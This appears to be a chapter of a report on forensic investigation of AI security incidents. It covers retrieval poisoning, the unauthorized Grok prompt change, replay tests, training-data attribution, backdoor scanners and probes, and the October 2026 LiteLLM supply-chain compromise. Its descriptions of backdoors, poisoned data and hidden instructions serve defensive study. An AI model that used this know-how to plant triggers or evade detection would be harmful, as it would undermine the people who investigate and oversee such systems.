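- unusually high use of tokens, which CoSAI links to attempts to copy a model's answers in bulk
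- a model version that nobody has approved for use

Each signal may look harmless alone, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend tracing, which gives every step of a conversation the same identifier. Analysts can then connect the question, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the answer.

A corrupted retrieval entry is harder to notice because honest customers trigger it with ordinary questions, so the insurer would have to monitor the documents instead of user behaviour. It would be worth checking a recently added file that suddenly contributes to 200 answers a day, and any answers that contradict the official policy wording.

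CoSAI advises organizations to measure normal activity before setting alert thresholds, to avoid false alarms. Investigators can use the same idea to decide whether the lack of a monitor was a cause. If they have suitable logs, they can run the proposed monitor on records of the attack and of an ordinary week. A monitor that flags the attack along with 3,000 innocent conversations would probably not have helped, because staff would have learned to ignore it.

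### The unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, to answers on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South Africa race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the Grok response bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

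The statement identifies the act and the control that failed, but it does not explain who the person was, what they wanted or how they avoided the review. Newsday quotes Jennifer Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, who thought someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. Her reading fits the replies, but she was judging from outside the company.

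CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but xAI's statement does not contain it. VentureBeat quotes the phrase from a reply by Grok. That reply is poor evidence because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any information about what happened inside the company.

If the change was unauthorized, the event meets the basic definition of an AI security incident, because Grok was running on instructions xAI had not approved, which compromised the system's integrity. It is less certain whether the event meets the stricter definition that Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) give in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, an updated account of their reporting form. That definition no longer covers potential compromises and still requires harm, for example to people's rights or to communities. The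 paper also calls for reporters to record the attacker's malicious intent. The replies arguably harmed communities, but xAI gave no evidence of intent. If someone with the authority to approve the change had ordered it, there would have been no compromise, and the case would be a failure of policy or judgment.

By xAI's account, this incident was a pipeline integrity failure because someone made an unauthorized change to a component that xAI controlled and released. It was also a human or process failure because that person bypassed a required review. The most useful root cause to record is that a prompt could reach the public without that review, because preventing this would stop both careless and malicious employees.

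xAI announced three repairs, which address different parts of the problem:

- **Review.** Additional checks would ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review. This addresses the root cause, and an effective check would have prevented the incident.
- **Transparency.** The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub for public comment. This could help outsiders notice a bad change, but someone who bypasses the review might also leave the change out of the published version.
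- **Monitoring.** A team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. xAI presented this as a way to respond faster if everything else failed, so its purpose was to shorten incidents.

The statement announced no measure against the individual. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI had blamed a similar change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said then that a rogue employee had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. Whatever xAI did about that employee, someone could still change the prompt without approval three months later. This supports Reason's argument that blaming a person can leave the underlying condition in place.

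The May repairs also had limits. In July 2025 Grok posted replies containing Nazi references, which xAI attributed to an update in an "upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed a line about not being afraid to offend people, but Willison found that it was missing from the history of the company's published prompts. This suggests that instructions could reach Grok by a route the published files did not cover. He recommended that the public collection update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

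Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was regularly publishing Grok's full system prompts by November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their leading systems. Published prompts can help outside investigators only if they match the prompts in use.

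## Gathering evidence that separates the possible causes

Different causes can produce the same bad output. Suppose the insurer's chatbot starts telling customers the wrong excess for flood claims. An attacker may have planted a false document in the retrieval store, poisoned the fine-tuning data or swapped the model file, or an employee may have uploaded last year's policy by mistake. To choose between these explanations, investigators need evidence that would look different under each one, and some of it disappears within seconds.

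### The order of work

An investigation can follow six steps:

1. Save the evidence that will disappear soonest, before anyone repairs the system.
2. Build a timeline that starts before the first known bad answer and includes every change to the model, prompts, documents and permissions.
3. List the rival causes, including the possibility that nobody attacked the system.
4. Write down what each cause would have left behind.
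5. Run the tests for which the rival causes predict different results.
6. State a level of confidence for each claim, and name the causes that remain possible.

Most of this follows Dehghantanha and Homayoun's workflow, which they call a first scaffold that still needs testing on real investigations. Writing the predictions down before testing is an extra safeguard, because investigators who already suspect one cause can easily read any result as support for it. The predictions for the wrong flood excess might look like this.

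| Possible cause | What it should leave behind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted a false document | The chatbot retrieved the document for the bad answers, and an outsider or a stolen account uploaded it | The answers stay wrong without the document |
| Someone poisoned the fine-tuning data | The error continues with an empty retrieval store | The model made the same error before fine-tuning |
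| Someone swapped the model file | The file's hash differs from the approved one | The hashes match |
| Nobody attacked the system | An employee uploaded the document during ordinary work, and it matches a genuine old policy | The text matches no policy the insurer ever issued |

An incident may have more than one of these causes. Microsoft's guidance on responding to AI incidents warns that bad behaviour can come from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved text and the user's input. Investigators may narrow down the contributing causes without isolating a single defect.

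### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in an "order of volatility", starting with processor memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent nine-layer order for AI systems.

| Layer | Evidence | Chance of saving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory, the working state of the chips that run the model | Very low; new requests overwrite it, and recovery usually needs tools installed beforehand |
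| 2 | The assembled context window: the system prompt, question and retrieved text behind one answer | Lost with the request unless the serving software logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Good only if a capture was already running |
| 4 | Host memory, including the state of the agent software | Possible in principle, but tools for reading it are immature |
| 5 | Serving logs | Good if logging was on |
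| 6 | The retrieval store | Good, but the store changes as people add and remove documents |
| 7 | Agent memory and saved records of tool calls | Good if the agent software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights and checkpoints | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Good for the original developer, who is often the only one with a copy |

The most informative evidence is often the hardest for the victim to reach. The context window could show whether a hidden instruction reached the model, but it may last only as long as the request. Training data that could show whether someone poisoned the model may survive for years, but usually on another company's servers.

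The order is a sensible default, though local settings can change it. If an agent rewrites its memory after every conversation, evidence there may be lost sooner than evidence in a log kept for 90 days. Responders should therefore know how long each of their systems keeps records.

Investigators also need to be able to show later that nobody altered the evidence. They hash each file when they copy it, and record who copied it, when, and who has handled it since. For a retrieval store, they need a timestamped snapshot, because the live store will keep changing.

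### Stopping an attack without erasing it

Responders can destroy evidence while trying to limit the harm. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including of the model's weights and the retrieval database. But its containment steps for systems with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A responder who does this before making copies may delete the only record of the attacker's instruction.

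Microsoft advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. This is right when data is leaking, and responders can still save evidence if they choose a reversible step. For example, the insurer can disable the records tool or hide a suspicious PDF from the search without deleting it. Restarting the server is riskier because it clears the first and fourth layers, and installing an older model over the current one may erase the altered weights.

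Sometimes responders can't delay a purge, for example when poisoned memory is spreading between agents. They should then copy whatever they can and record what they deleted and when. They should also include every containment step in the timeline, since a filter added at noon could explain why the attack no longer works at one o'clock.

### Three levels of access

What investigators can prove depends on which evidence they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access.

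| Access | What investigators hold | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| White-box (full internals) | Weights, training data and pipeline, as well as deployment records | Whether the fault is in the model, and possibly which data or change put it there |
| Grey-box (deployment records) | Logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool calls, but no weights or training data | How an input led to an action, and whether removing a document stops it |
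| Black-box (inputs and outputs) | Questions, answers, timing and the reported model version | That the system misbehaves, and with which inputs, but rarely why |

Companies that deploy someone else's model usually have grey-box access, but real cases often fall between levels of access. The insurer, for example, has the weights it downloaded and its own fine-tuning data, but not the supplier's original training data.

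### The financial-adviser case

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with their invented financial firm, whose AI assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product and made an unauthorized transaction. Three parties investigate the incident.

The model's provider, which has white-box access, uses training-data attribution to link the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. This method estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the link to poisoned examples as a high-confidence finding.

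The financial firm has grey-box access and compares prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and policy-check logs. A suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the steering by itself, and the policy checks ran as the firm had configured them. The firm reaches medium confidence about how the harm passed through its deployment.

An outside regulator with black-box access builds a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the original, and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic. It cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or its inputs, and the provider has since updated the model, so the regulator has low confidence about the cause.

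The three grades apply to different claims, so the provider's high confidence does not settle the whole case. Poisoned examples may explain the steering, but they don't explain why the firm's software allowed the transaction. Policy checks can run as configured even when the configuration is bad, so investigators should also look for an architecture vulnerability in the authorization layer.

"High confidence" also seems too strong for a finding based on attribution alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves describe attribution methods as indicators that are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider could strengthen its case by retraining the model without the suspect examples and checking whether the steering stops.

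### Replaying the incident

In a replay, investigators give the system the same input again but change one condition. For example, running a question with and without a retrieved document helps them tell a fault in the document from one in the model. Because a model's answers to the same input vary, they need to run each version many times.

Suppose the insurer's investigators ask the flood question 20 times with a suspicious document and 20 times without it:

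- With the document, the wrong excess appears in 18 of 20 runs, or 90 per cent.
- Without it, the wrong excess appears in 1 of 20 runs, or 5 per cent.

If the document made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100 million, by Fisher's exact test. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the rates themselves are wide, at about 68 to 99 per cent with the document and about 0.1 to 25 per cent without it. These calculations assume independent runs, so investigators should first switch off any cache that returns saved answers.

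If the measured rates are accurate, about 90 of every 100 customers whose questions retrieved the document would receive a wrong answer, compared with about 5 without it. The document therefore passes the but-for test for most of the errors, although the replay cannot show which customers would have received a wrong answer anyway.

Several questions remain open:

- Did anyone attack the system? An old policy that an employee uploaded by mistake could produce exactly the same result. The upload history and the text itself are better evidence of intent.
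- Is the model also at fault? The document might contain a phrase that triggers a backdoor. Investigators can give the same document to an unrelated model and see whether it makes the same error.
- What caused the wrong answer without the document? It could be an ordinary mistake or the effect of another bad file, and one case is too few to tell.
- Does the replay match the incident? A different model version, system prompt or randomness setting could change both rates.

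Removing a document can also change more than intended, because the search may put the next best match in its place. Replacing the document with a harmless one of similar length gives a fairer comparison. If an attacker planted two documents and either is enough to cause the incident, removing only one will change nothing and make it look harmless. Investigators should therefore remove suspicious documents in groups as well as one at a time.

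When there are too many documents to test by hand, software can narrow the search. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a method that detected over 90 per cent of attacks on the model Phi-4-mini, with a false-alarm rate just over 10 per cent. The method is accurate enough for choosing which documents to replay, but too many of its alarms would be false to treat each one as a finding.

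Replay can also check whether a repair worked, but it takes many runs. If the wrong answer does not appear in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without an error. The result covers only the inputs tested, which is why Microsoft recommends continued monitoring under varied conditions after a repair.

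### Matching the logs

Log correlation means joining different systems' records of the same event. The insurer's investigators would start from the traced steps behind one wrong answer and follow each retrieved document back to its upload and the account responsible. CoSAI also recommends checking ordinary records, such as web server and database logs.

Comparing when events happened is particularly good for ruling out causes. A document that arrived on Tuesday cannot explain a wrong answer from Monday. The method is weaker at proving a cause. For example, if an insurer installed a new model and received a suspicious document on the same afternoon, investigators need to replay the incident to separate their effects.

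Mismatched clocks and missing log entries can also mislead investigators. If two servers' clocks differ by five minutes, a tool call may seem to come before the question that caused it, so investigators should first compare the clocks using an event that both servers recorded. A missing entry is evidence that an event didn't happen only if logging was working, which investigators can check by looking for routine entries from the same minutes.

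Investigators who use AI to summarize logs face a further risk because the logs may contain the attacker's instructions. CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools and suggests running them in isolated environments. A person should also read the original entries behind any important conclusion.

### Comparing the weights

Comparing a suspect model with a known good copy can show whether someone changed it after approval. Investigators first compare the files' hashes. If the hashes differ, they can subtract one set of weights from the other to see which parts of the model changed. This helps distinguish tampering in the insurer's own pipeline from a fault that was already in the supplier's model.

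If the deployed model's hash matches the reference copy's, both could still contain a backdoor that the supplier shipped. Different hashes may have a harmless explanation, since engineers also change weights when they fine-tune a model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Subtracting one version's weights from the other's shows which weights changed, but not how the change affects the model's behavior, so investigators should load each version in turn and replay the incident.

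Without a good copy, investigators can look for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a multi-year US intelligence research programme on finding backdoors. The researchers found that this analysis was fast and most effective on small models, especially with other models for reference. It was much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

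### Tracing behaviour to training data

Investigators use training-data attribution to find out how the model would have behaved without a particular training example. Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate the answer. Many use gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. An example scores highly if that change would make the bad output more likely.

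The results depend heavily on the method. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on poisoned science questions. They then tried to find the poisoned examples with four attribution methods, each paired with four ways of measuring the bad behaviour. The best pair scored 0.872 on a precision measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.105. Thirteen of the sixteen pairs scored 0.22 or less.

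The best method, TracIn, adds up an example's effects across checkpoints saved during training. It did best when it measured the model's preference for the wrong answer itself. When it measured the model's fit to the whole response, including the explanation, its score fell to 0.481. An investigator who uses a good method with the wrong measurement could therefore miss much of the poisoned data.

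Li and colleagues also tested whether the suspected examples contributed to the attack. Removing the 10 per cent of examples that the best pair ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 80.9 per cent to about 5 per cent, with little effect on normal accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than a high score because it comes close to a direct but-for test.

Accuracy also varies between models. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. It measured how often its method scored a randomly chosen insecure example above a randomly chosen secure one, which would happen half the time by chance. The figure was 86.5 per cent for a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model. In the financial-adviser case, the provider's confidence in its method should depend on tests of that method on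 the model involved.

Some organizations don't keep the data needed to calculate gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool for models that complete code. A language model first describes the unsafe logic in a bad completion. CodeTracer then finds the 500 most similar training files and asks the language model whether each contains the same logic.

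In tests with 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, CodeTracer missed 3 per cent or less of the poisoned files, while older methods generally missed most of them. In one test it also flagged 40 clean files, which made up about two-thirds of all the files it flagged. A person can review 60 files in a day, so the tool is useful for narrowing the search, but it would be unsafe to accuse every contributor whose files it flags.

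CodeTracer also can't establish that an attack happened, because it looks for code with the same unsafe behaviour, which a careless programmer could have written. Gao and colleagues assume that a backdoor caused the bad completion and that the person reporting it is honest. They acknowledge that an attacker could invent a report to mislead investigators, and suggest human review.

Training examples can have effects in combination that they don't have alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model learn that the trigger is what matters. An investigator who retrained a model on only the suspicious examples might see no backdoor and wrongly rule them out as the cause. A better test is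 to remove the suspicious examples and retrain on the rest of the dataset.

### Checking for a backdoor

One way to check for a backdoor is trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it needs a lot of computing power.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on models memorizing some of their poisoned training data. It prompts the model to leak such text, then looks for phrases that cause distinctive patterns in the model's outputs and internal attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean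 models. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output, and it recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them.

The scanner's premise may not hold for every backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 generated samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The scanner may therefore find little when a trigger has no fixed wording.

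Investigators can also train a simple classifier, or probe, on a model's internal activity. Reese and colleagues report an average accuracy score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance, for backdoors that produced the attacker's text immediately after the trigger. The score fell to 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later. They trained these probes with known triggers, which investigators often don't have in a real incident. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the resulting behaviour. To test whether a feature does, investigators can suppress it and see whether the bad output stops.

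False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scanner that catches 96.55 per cent of backdoors in adapters for image-generating models, with a false-alarm rate of 10.95 per cent. If 10 of 1,000 adapters had backdoors, the scanner would catch about 10 but flag about 108 clean adapters, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. An alarm is more likely to be correct when other evidence already points to that adapter.

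Even a working trigger does not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. Microsoft also noted when it announced the scanner that benign failures could produce backdoor-like behaviour. Investigators need separate evidence that someone planted the trigger, and they must check that the input contained the trigger during the incident. A backdoor remains possible even if the scan finds nothing.

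### When the model has changed since the incident

A company that rents a model through an online interface, or API, may be unable to replay an incident on the same system. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers may change their hardware and software to improve performance, or alter the model to block new attacks. A replay a week later might not reproduce the incident because the provider has fixed the fault, and investigators could wrongly conclude that the original report was mistaken.

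Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record linking an observed behaviour to the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it. A version name in a log is weaker evidence, because a provider could change the settings and keep the name. Attestation is still a proposal without a standard mechanism. It also would not bring back a retired model, so investigators should ask the provider early to preserve the version involved.

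Customers can send the same test prompts every day and look for changes in the answers. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token and make changes easier to detect than text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that they can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression and a new system prompt among the possible causes, and treats detection as a statistical test that can raise false alarms or miss real changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also shift a model's outputs through undocumented settings, so a shift alone doesn't prove that the provider secretly substituted a cheaper model.

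Tests for identifying the model have mixed results. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes one that used eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy. It also cites research that found software-only tests unreliable at detecting subtle model substitutions. An outside investigator may be able to show that a service changed from one day to the next, but will usually need the provider's records to explain why.

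### Records worth keeping

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a fictional investigation that lacks adequate records. A hidden instruction in an FAQ makes a call-centre assistant tell customers that all returns are free. None of the companies involved can find a trace of the change, so the cause stays unknown and managers return the project to a trial. The institute recommends recording the retrieved sources and the full prompt for each answer.

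CoSAI recommends a longer list of records. The following selection adds some that the tests above require.

| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, retrieved text and raw answer | Did hostile text reach the model, and what did the model produce? |
| Document hashes and upload history | Who added the document, and has anyone changed it? |
| Tool calls, results and the account used | What did the model do, and which permissions allowed it? |
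| Model version, file hash, system prompt and randomness settings | Is the replayed system the same one? |
| Time, user and a shared trace identifier | Which records belong to the same event? |
| Approved weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning data | Did someone change the model, and which examples affected it? |
| Responders' own actions | Did containment change the system's behaviour? |

Raw answers are important because a replay may never reproduce them. If an organization trains on its customers' questions, CoSAI also recommends tracking which questions enter the training data, so that investigators can trace poisoned text from a conversation to a later model.

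Keeping everything would create a privacy risk, since an insurer's prompts contain addresses, medical details and bank accounts. Microsoft notes that minimal logging and short retention protect privacy but leave investigators with less evidence, and advises organizations to settle this conflict before an incident. The insurer could keep full text for 30 days under restricted access, keep hashes and document identifiers for longer, and suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a suspected attack. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a surviving document is the one the model read, but they can't recover a deleted document from it.

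## A worked case: the LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, an attacker got the LiteLLM project to publish a malicious version of its software. Two days later, the company behind the project released a root-cause analysis detailed enough to classify each step of the attack by cause.

### Why LiteLLM holds valuable credentials

LiteLLM is open-source software for calling more than 100 AI model services through one format. Many organizations run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and tracks each team's spending. If the insurer used three providers, its gateway would need a key for each. The gateway keeps these keys together in a database, so an attacker who takes over one server can get them all, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*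 (Cornelißen, 2026) calls them the most valuable keys in an organization's AI systems.

The malicious release, version 1.107.0, stole credentials from computers that installed it, including the gateway's provider keys. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of affected organizations is unknown. One build server can download the same package many times, and *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) notes that nobody knows how many systems installed it.

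Neely also observes that the incident involved no model. It still fits the basic definition of an AI security incident, because the gateway is part of the AI systems that send their requests through it.

### From a leaked key to a signed release

The company's final account is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by its director of security and one of its engineers. Most of the exact times below, all in UTC, come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

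1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose code changes. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub access token stored there. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and had no added restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.
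3. At 22:11 that evening, the attacker added code to temporary branches of internal repositories. Automated jobs ran the code, which sent the attacker any credentials the jobs could read, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these jobs minutes later.
4. On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08, the attacker changed the release pipeline to take its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker had first tried to get a change of this kind approved and failed, so used the owner's token to override the repository's protections.
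5. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally had to come from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release.
6. The pipeline published the malicious package at 11:39 on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, followed at 11:46.
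7. At 12:06, Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack. LiteLLM became aware of the malicious release shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, and LiteLLM had dealt with the Docker images by 14:20.

Overwriting the commit in May could not make the key secret again, because someone might already have copied it, so the only reliable fix was to revoke the key. Jensen and Wang's post links to the old commit on GitHub.

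The owner's token was unusually powerful because GitHub issues this kind of token after a user passes two-factor authentication and does not ask for the second factor again, even before sensitive changes. The attacker could therefore switch off the protections on the release repository without the owner's phone or password.

### How long each step went unnoticed

The published times show how long LiteLLM had to notice or interrupt each stage.

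| Interval | Length | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Key published to key used | 136 days | Staff revoke the key |
| Theft of the engineers' tokens to release | 10 days, 13 hours and 28 minutes | An alert about the unusual jobs leads staff to replace the tokens |
| First pipeline change to release | 91 minutes | An alert about the disabled protections leads staff to stop the release |
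| Release to Machluf's report | 27 minutes | LiteLLM notices a release that nobody planned |
| Machluf's report to PyPI quarantine | 77 minutes | Staff act on the report sooner |
| Publication of the Docker images to their removal | 154 minutes | Someone with access to the Docker registry is on call |

Detection during any of the first three intervals could have prevented the release. Afterwards, it could only limit the number of downloads.

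The package was available on PyPI for 104 minutes, 27 before Machluf's report and 77 after it. If all 49,000 downloads came from PyPI at a steady rate, there were about 470 a minute, or roughly 13,000 before the report and 36,000 after it. The quarantine took about 25 minutes once LiteLLM knew about the release. If the same response had started at 12:06, the package would have been available for about 52 minutes and downloaded about 24,500 times, half as many.

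This estimate is rough because downloads rarely arrive at a steady rate. It is also unclear whether Machluf's report reached LiteLLM immediately. If it went elsewhere first, some of the delay came from forwarding it, and a better-publicized contact address might help more than faster responses from staff.

The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour after the PyPI quarantine because it was about six in the morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry.

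LiteLLM's users had little time to protect themselves. Martin reports that Wiz found the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the release, and less than three hours after the quarantine, to see which AI models the credentials could access. Users who waited for the next morning's news to replace their keys could have been too late, although no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October.

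### Coding the causes

The table applies the six working categories to LiteLLM's side of the incident. The repairs and owners are suggestions based on the published account.

| Condition | Category | Evidence | The same events without it | Repair | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM published the master key | Human or process failure | The company links to the commit | The attacker cannot enter the platform with this key | Block commits that contain keys | Team that runs the repository |
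| Nobody revoked the key | Human or process failure | The company's admission; the key worked in October | The key fails on 10 October | Keep a leak open until someone has tested that the key no longer works | Security team |
| The platform held the owner's unrestricted token | Architecture vulnerability | The company's analysis | The attacker can propose changes but cannot override protections | Use a separate account that can only propose changes | Agent Platform team |
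| Automated jobs could read two engineers' tokens | Architecture vulnerability | Jobs run on 10 October | The attacker has to act as the owner throughout, which is easier to notice | Keep engineers' personal tokens out of automated jobs | Build engineers |
| One owner could override the release repository's protections | Architecture vulnerability | The attacker did so after failing to get approval | The pipeline change waits for an approval it does not get | Require a second person for such changes | Organization owner, with GitHub |
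| The attacker changed the pipeline's source | Pipeline integrity failure | Changes made between 10:08 and 11:08 | The pipeline builds LiteLLM's real code | Check the source against a fixed address before signing | Release engineers |
| LiteLLM relaxed the approval rule | Human or process failure | The company's admission | Open: the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway | Restore the rule and review any exception | Engineering managers |
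| Nobody stopped the attacker between 10 and 21 October | Detection gap | The company learned of the malicious release only after publication | LiteLLM replaces the tokens before the release | Alert on deleted job records and overridden protections | Security team |
| The response took 77 minutes after the outside report | Detection gap | Published times | The release still happens, with fewer downloads | Watch the reporting address and keep registry staff on call | Security team |

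The published account gives no sign of a data provenance failure. LiteLLM would not record a supply-chain compromise either, because the attack did not reach it through another organization's altered component, but users who installed the release would.

The relaxed approval rule is the hardest condition to judge. The attacker exploited it within days, which suggests it was a cause, but Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway. They believe the attacker used separate engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log.

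The events of that morning support this argument, though it also suits the company. The attacker had already overridden one set of protections when a quieter method failed, and would probably have overridden another. The old rule might still have helped by forcing the attacker to make one more visible change. Investigators could check whether removing the rule would have triggered an alert. If not, relaxing it probably made little difference to the outcome.

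The engineers' tokens raise a similar problem. They made the attack harder to notice, but the owner's token might have been enough for the release. If the engineers' tokens delayed detection, they are a contributing cause, even if the attacker didn't need them.

Of the possible root causes, the owner's token requires the least speculation. If the token could only have proposed changes, the attacker would have had no direct way to override the release protections or run jobs across every repository. Restricting the token would also have limited the harm if the platform had been breached another way, such as through a software flaw or by a dishonest employee.

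### The first diagnosis

LiteLLM said on the day of the attack that it believed it had identified the attack chain. The Korean summary reported early on 23 October that the company thought the attacker had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. The company had not yet confirmed how the attacker first got in.

This theory was plausible because LiteLLM had disclosed a fault in March that could write callers' credentials into its software's logs in plain text. Investigators who remembered that fault had good reason to look at logs first.

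The analysis published at 21:00 on 23 October gave a different source for the tokens. The attacker had used the key from May to take the owner's token from the Agent Platform, and had then stolen the engineers' tokens through automated jobs. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that some of the company's earlier beliefs were inaccurate or incomplete, and call their post the definitive account. The company kept the original text of the first report and added a dated correction.

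If the first account had stood, LiteLLM would probably have taken the exposed server off the internet, removed tokens from its logs and replaced the developers' tokens. These sensible precautions would not have revoked the master key or restricted the Agent Platform's token, so the attacker could have returned with the same key and taken whatever new token the platform held.

LiteLLM's emergency response offered some protection against this mistake. The company assumed that the attacker had every credential it owned, removed almost everyone from its GitHub organization, and began revoking every token on every internal system. This might have revoked the master key even if nobody knew it was important. But staff would not have learned that a key on their revocation list had stayed active since May, and the same thing could have happened after the next leak.

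The news article *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), published about 13 hours before the analysis, correctly attributes the attack to compromised GitHub tokens. This explains how the attacker reached the pipeline but not why the tokens were available, so the root cause should still have been recorded as "unknown" that morning.

### The March compromise and its repairs

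Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM once in 2026. On 24 March, they published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran in its build process.

JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* attributes the compromise to LiteLLM's build process, which downloaded the newest version of Trivy each time it ran, without fixing a version number or checking the file's hash. When attackers released a malicious version, LiteLLM installed it automatically. A security advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) reports that this exposed an access token and that the attackers then uploaded the two packages.

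Accounts of the last step differ. LiteLLM's initial evidence suggested the attackers bypassed its release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports instead that they took over a maintainer's GitHub account and used the build pipeline. The advisory fits LiteLLM's version better. In either case, LiteLLM's record for the March incident should start with a supply-chain compromise, whereas the October incident started with LiteLLM's own leaked key.

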